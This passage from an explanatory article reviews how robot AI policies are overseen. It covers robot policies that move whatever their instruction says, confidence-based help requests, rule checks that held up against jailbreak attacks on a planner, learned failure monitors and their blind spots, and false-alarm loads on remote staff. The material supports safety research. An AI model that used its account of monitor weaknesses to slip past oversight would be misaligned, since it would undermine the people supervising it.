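Jang and colleagues also tried putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, but all six policies still moved. In one policy, the added sentence cut success on genuine tasks from 75.5% to 1.0%. Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 also received impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese". Both always moved, and one completed some other task in 61% of runs and the other in 73%.

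Although the same two policies moved the robot whatever the instruction was, the instruction did determine which possible task the robot carried out. When the researchers replaced the instruction with one for a different task in the same kitchen, the policies completed the new task in 92% and 96% of runs.

When a reviewer rejects a step, the software must therefore block the policy's output and send a command to hold position, rather than just delete the text and leave the policy running. It should also block the output and hold position while the robot waits for approval.

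Jang and colleagues also tested two automatic remedies. The first compares the policy's opening action chunk with the one it produces for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if they are nearly identical. This worked for five of the six policies, where it wrongly blocked at most 5% of genuine requests. With π0.5, it blocked 22% of genuine requests and let 34% of runs with the nonsense instruction "xxx" go ahead.

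The second remedy was to train a policy on examples in which the right response is to stay still. The retrained policies never completed a task when the instruction was empty or meaningless, although the arm often drifted by several centimetres. When the instruction named missing objects, they still completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs. Leap-VLA learned to halt in such cases from examples with missing objects, so the choice of examples probably matters a lot.

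### Policies that do follow language

By contrast, other robots, including RT-H, *Yell At Your Robot* and SRT-H, responded well when people corrected them in words. Their developers trained them on short commands matched to short stretches of movement, much as Park and colleagues did with their richer instructions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such training makes policies follow the commands, but object that these policies only carry out the kinds of command they were trained on.

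A limited vocabulary may be enough for a reviewer. An interface could offer only the phrases that the developers have trained and tested, such as "move left" or "use the other mug", and refuse free text, which might have no effect. Reviewers couldn't ask for everything they wanted, but the phrases on offer would work.

The successful corrections also came from physical robots, while most of the negative results come from simulation. Simulated tests may exaggerate the problem, since many of them pair each scene with a single task. A real kitchen allows dozens of tasks, so a policy trained there on varied requests would have to use the wording to select the right one. Park and colleagues also used simulated images to test policies trained on recordings of real robots, and this mismatch may have made the policies worse at everything, including following advice.

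But recordings from real robots can have the same weakness. Lian and colleagues trained a policy on two large collections of them without giving it instructions. Its error in predicting movements was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for a policy that received instructions. They call these errors comparable. The error was still more than 50% higher without instructions, so the instructions clearly helped, but the policy could predict a lot from the images alone.

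Better training helps on physical robots too. LangForce trains a policy to produce movements that depend on the instruction and not just on the scene. In tests with a real arm and four kinds of vegetable, the policy completed 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the same kind of policy trained without LangForce. Lin and colleagues trained a policy on ordinary data combined with 33,000 short movements paired with words but no images. It averaged 83.3% success on physical tasks, 45 points higher than without this preparation. Both results measure task completion, so they are only indirect evidence that the policies obey a plan.

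None of these studies tested Helix 02 or Gemini Robotics 2.5, and larger systems with more varied training may follow the plan more faithfully. A developer could check with a fairly simple test of ten trials, each with the same two mugs on the counter and the same starting position, in which the planner's step alternates between "grasp the blue mug" and "grasp the white mug". A policy that ignored the colour would reach for the named mug in all ten trials only about once in a thousand such tests.

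To test the sentence "keep the mug upright", the developer could put a tilt sensor in the mug and compare 20 runs with the sentence to 20 without it. If the tilt is about the same, the sentence has little or no effect, and the robot needs a tilt limit in the software that checks its movements.

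## Can automatic monitors decide when to call a person?

When a person can't check every output of a robot, software called a runtime monitor could check the robot's outputs or state while it works and show the person only what looks suspicious. This is called selective review. The tea robot could then produce 3,000 actions in its minute, and a person would have to look only if the monitor flagged something.

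The monitor can miss a fault, in which case nobody reviews it. It can also raise a false alarm, which wastes the person's time, or raise a correct alarm too late.

### Planners that ask when they are unsure

Selective review is easiest at the planner, because the robot can usually stand still while it waits for an answer. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes a language-model planner ask for help when more than one next step seems plausible. In one example, a person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.

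The planner first writes several possible steps as a multiple-choice list that includes "none of these". The software then reads the probability that the language model assigns to each option. KnowNo sets a threshold for these probabilities using conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on past cases with known answers. A round cut-off such as 80% would be arbitrary, because language models are often overconfident.

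Suppose the developers of the tea robot have 19 past requests, and want the right step to be among the options that the planner keeps in at least 90% of new cases. They would proceed like this:

1. For each past request, they record the probability that the model gave to the right step. Sorted from the lowest, these are 0.08, 0.22, 0.31 and so on.
2. They take the second-lowest value, 0.22, as the threshold.
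3. For a new request, the planner keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.22.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

If someone asks for "my mug" and the model gives 0.55 to the blue mug, 0.30 to the white one and 0.15 to everything else, two options remain and the robot asks. If the blue mug gets 0.85, the robot picks it up.

The second-lowest value works because of a simple ranking argument. If the new request resembles the old ones, the probability of its right step is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only in the lowest two places, which is 10% of the time. For $N$ past cases and an allowed error rate $\varepsilon$, the developers take the $k$-th lowest value, where

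$$k = \lfloor (N+1)\,\varepsilon \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. An error rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 past cases, since $k$ would otherwise be zero.

In tests on simulated and physical robots, KnowNo generally needed less human help than other methods to reach the success rate the researchers had chosen. But its guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so a robot that asked about everything would satisfy it. The guarantee is also an average, so the planner could be right in nearly all routine cases and wrong in half of the unusual ones. It no longer holds if a family's requests differ from the ones the developers collected.

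### Checking plans against rules

KnowNo doesn't call a person when the planner is confident, even if the planned step is harmful. RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran, George Pappas and colleagues published in 2025, instead checks the plan against general safety rules that people wrote beforehand, using the robot's current map of its surroundings.

A separate language model, which doesn't receive the user's instructions, turns the general rules into exact constraints for the current scene. A list of forbidden commands would not be enough, because the same command can be safe in one scene and dangerous in another. If the rule is to protect children from hot liquids and the map shows a toddler on the rug, the constraint might forbid the tea robot from entering the rug area while holding the mug.

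RoboGuard writes its constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A rule about the stove could look like this:

$$\square\,(\text{stove on} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{stove off})$$

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some later point", so whenever the plan turns the stove on, it must turn it off later. Ordinary software can check the whole plan against this rule, so it would detect a missing step. If the plan breaks a constraint, RoboGuard searches for the closest plan that obeys them all. A developer who wanted selective review could have the software call a person at that point.

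When the researchers attacked the planner with jailbreaks, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without hurting performance on safe plans. The warning comes before the robot moves, so even a check that takes several seconds would only delay the task. However, the constraints depend on the map, so if the map doesn't show the toddler, the software approves the route across the rug.

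### Detectors for a policy that is about to fail

Unlike these two methods, the plan-matching check by Wu and colleagues checks the movements themselves, but it needs a simulator to predict the outcome of each one. Learned failure detectors are faster. They compute a score during each attempt at a task and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The detectors differ mainly in the information they use. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that reads the numbers inside a VLA's last layer, which differ between successful and failed attempts, even across tasks. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful attempts. Its best version gives a higher failure score when the camera images and joint readings look unfamiliar.

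*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two detectors. The first compares successive action chunks. Two chunks computed half a second apart both contain targets for some of the same moments, and if these targets keep conflicting, the policy is probably behaving erratically. The second is a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress.

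A more recent detector, VLA-TuG, also takes the policy's internal numbers as input. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained it on the part of each failed attempt that came before the mistake. They reasoned that a network trained on the aftermath learns to recognize attempts that have already failed, when it needs to recognize those about to fail.

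| Detector | What it reads | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | the policy's internal numbers | under 1 ms |
| VLA-TuG | the policy's internal numbers | 0.12 ms |
| FAIL-Detect, best version | images and joint readings | 33–40 ms |
| Sentinel, chunk comparison | 256 alternative chunks | 1.45 s, as measured by Xu and colleagues |
| Sentinel, video | camera images so far | 14 s on average with GPT-4o |

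### How many failures they catch

SAFE tested its monitor on a physical arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, using 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at each. The better version of the monitor scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 87% of the time on tasks it had trained on, but only 64% of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50%.

FAIL-Detect had a similar weakness. Its best versions averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on physical robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing would again give 50%. When Xu and colleagues changed the conditions, for instance by crumpling a towel the robot had to fold, some versions flagged nearly every attempt, including the successful ones.

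Sentinel did better in a small test in which a robot pushed a chair. It caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful attempts. A detector that misses a quarter of failures would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time, so this result is compatible with a fairly wide range of true detection rates.

These percentages don't show whether the alarm came before the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues counted a detection only if it came at or before the moment the mistake became apparent, which a Gemini model had marked on the video. Their method lets the developer set both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of timely detection. It either finds a threshold that should meet both or reports that it can't. The table shows three such settings in simulated tasks with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy.

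| Requested limits | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: failures caught in time | New tasks: false alarms | New tasks: failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 20% false alarms, at least 35% caught | 10% | 58% | 16% | 37% |
| at most 30%, at least 45% | 15% | 68% | 25% | 51% |
| at most 50%, at least 65% | 31% | 85% | 59% | 78% |

These averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the table leaves out runs in which it found no threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the experiment 14 times with different training data or different tasks held back, and the method found a threshold in only seven to ten of the 14 runs for these settings. Still, a failed search is useful to a developer, who learns before selling the robot that its monitor can't meet the required limits.

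On a physical arm, VLA-TuG caught 48% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. In the same comparison, SAFE caught 25% on the new tasks. A detector that flagged attempts at random from the start would catch 20%, so both detectors were only slightly better than chance at giving a timely warning on tasks they hadn't been trained on.

### What false alarms cost

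Suppose a monitor checks one action chunk a second and wrongly flags 1% of them. It makes 3,600 checks an hour, so it makes 36 false calls an hour for each robot. A person who supervises ten robots gets 360 false calls an hour, or one every ten seconds.

The next table shows what this means for that person if calls come at random, the person answers them in order, and every review takes the same amount of time.

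| Length of each review | Share of the person's time | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 30% | 0.6 s |
| 6 s | 60% | 4.5 s |
| 9 s | 90% | about 40 s |
| 10 s or more | 100% | grows without limit |

The person can keep up if each review takes 3 seconds, but at 9 seconds they have hardly any time to spare, and a real alarm would wait in the queue behind several false ones. Cutting the load to one false call per robot per hour would require the monitor to wrongly flag no more than about one chunk in 3,600, or 0.03%.

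The published false-alarm rates count whole attempts, not single chunks, so they look much higher than 1%. If the tea task has 60 chunks and the monitor flags 1% of them independently, it interrupts 45% of successful attempts. The 10% in the top row of the VLA-TuG table would correspond to about 0.2% per chunk. At that rate, a robot doing one-minute tasks without a break would raise about six false alarms an hour, and ten robots would raise about 60. False alarms probably cluster, because an odd shadow that triggers one check will trigger the next one too. Software can merge each cluster into a single call.

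A second difficulty is that robots sold to the public should fail far less often than robots in these tests. If $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $c$ the share of failures that the monitor catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}$$

In the simulated tests with GR00T, 58% of attempts failed, so most alarms were real. If a household robot failed in only 2% of attempts, and the monitor still caught 58% of failures and raised false alarms on 10% of successful attempts, only about one alarm in ten would be real. A person who finds nothing wrong nine times out of ten may start to dismiss alarms without checking properly. A monitor can therefore become less useful as the robot improves, unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

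### Warnings that come in time

A warning helps only if it comes early enough for the person to act before the harm. The earlier lead-time condition, with $r$ for the review and $d$ for the link delay, needs two more terms here: the wait in the queue, $q$, and the time the robot takes to stop, $s$. If the robot keeps moving until the person answers, the time $w$ between the alarm and the harm has to satisfy

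$$w > q + r + d + s$$

The alarm has to come 3.5 seconds before the harm if there is no queue, the review takes 3 seconds, the link delay is 0.2 seconds and stopping takes 0.3 seconds. For the person with ten robots and 6-second reviews, it has to come 11 seconds before.

The detectors rarely allow that much time. In the physical tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, failed grasps made up 57% of failures and happened 4.7 seconds into the attempt on average, so even an alarm at the start would typically have given a person less than 5 seconds. Sentinel's alarms in the chair test came 9.6 seconds into the attempt on average, and Agia and colleagues say their method detects failures as they occur, not before. Some of FAIL-Detect's alarms coincided with an object slipping from the gripper, which would be too late for a person to save the tea robot's mug.

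The condition is much easier to meet if the robot stops automatically when the monitor raises an alarm. Then $w$ only has to exceed the stopping time plus the time until the monitor's next check, and the person can take as long as they need. False alarms reduce working time. At 36 stops an hour, each with an average of 4.5 seconds in the queue and 6 seconds of review, the tea robot would stand still for about a tenth of the hour. That seems acceptable for making tea if stopping is safe. Stopping with a hot mug above someone's lap isn't safe, so the robot should move the mug away first.

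Developers can also try to get earlier warnings. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the consequences of a proposed movement and estimates the risk before the robot carries it out. At best, this gains roughly the time the movement takes, and a slow check would use up part of it. Li and colleagues warn that a safety check can make the right decision too late when milliseconds matter. Agia and colleagues deal with this by giving their slow video model only the failures that can wait, such as a stalled robot, because an answer after 14 seconds is still useful if nothing has moved.

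Software could handle some alarms without calling a person. VLA-TuG also estimates the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. In simulated tasks that were new to it, its three most likely types included the right one in 56 to 60% of cases, compared with about 43% for guessing. Software could use this estimate to let the robot retry a missed grasp by itself and call a person about a wrong object. Podolinsky and colleagues showed examples of software pausing the policy, moving the hand towards the right place and then letting the policy continue. They did not measure how often this works.

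### Shared blind spots

A monitor may make the same mistakes as the policy it checks. If the policy mistakes drain cleaner for milk, its internal numbers could look like those from a confident, successful pour, and a monitor that reads only those numbers would miss the error. KnowNo has the same weakness when the planner is confident and wrong.

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on simulated failures in which the policy mostly moved smoothly and consistently but didn't accomplish the task. The chunk comparison alone caught 44% of them. Adding the video model raised this to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The two detectors looked for different signs of trouble, so each could catch failures that the other missed.

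A second monitor helps less if it misses the same failures as the first. Two monitors that each miss 30% of failures will together miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same ones. A developer can make independent misses more likely by basing the second monitor on a different model, a ceiling camera, touch sensors, or fixed rules that apply whatever the policy outputs, such as speed limits and control barrier functions.

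*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that simple readings of the internal numbers of π0.5, a robot policy, matched or outperformed external vision-language models at detecting failed tasks, while using less computation. The policy's internals may contain information that isn't obvious on video. It therefore makes sense to run an internal detector all the time, since it needs little computation, and combine it with an external check that is less likely to make the same errors.

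The detectors also have a more basic limitation because their developers define failure as not completing the task. Fan and colleagues found that successful runs can still break safety limits. A detector trained on such runs would learn to treat them as successes, even those with dangerous force. To catch unsafe runs that complete the task, developers would have to label them as failures or rely on separate limits.

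### Remote staff for warehouse robots and cars

Companies already use selective review where the machine can wait. Plus One Robotics makes software for robot arms that pick up parcels in warehouses. When the software can't work out how to pick up an item, it sends an image to a remote worker, whom the company calls a crew chief. The worker marks where to grasp, and the arm carries out the movement.

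The company has advertised that one person can support up to 50 robots. Suppose each robot handles 1,000 parcels an hour and a person takes 5 seconds to answer each question (both numbers are illustrative). One person can then give at most 720 answers an hour, so the robots can ask about no more than 1.4% of their 50,000 parcels. If 50 tea robots each raised 36 false alarms an hour and each review took 6 seconds, the reviews would need three people working without a break.

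Waymo's driverless cars in the United States also send questions to remote staff, such as how to get past a blocked lane. Staff look at the camera images and answer the question or suggest a route. According to Waymo, the car stays in control and can reject the suggestion. Since the car brakes and steers by itself, its immediate safety doesn't depend on how quickly a person reacts.

Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at a time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants were busy half the time, they could answer about 1.4 questions per vehicle per hour. A fleet with 36 false alarms per vehicle would overwhelm them.

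Average rates can also hide sudden peaks. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across part of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the traffic jams. Household robots could cause a similar backlog if a software update made all their monitors start calling people too often at the same time.
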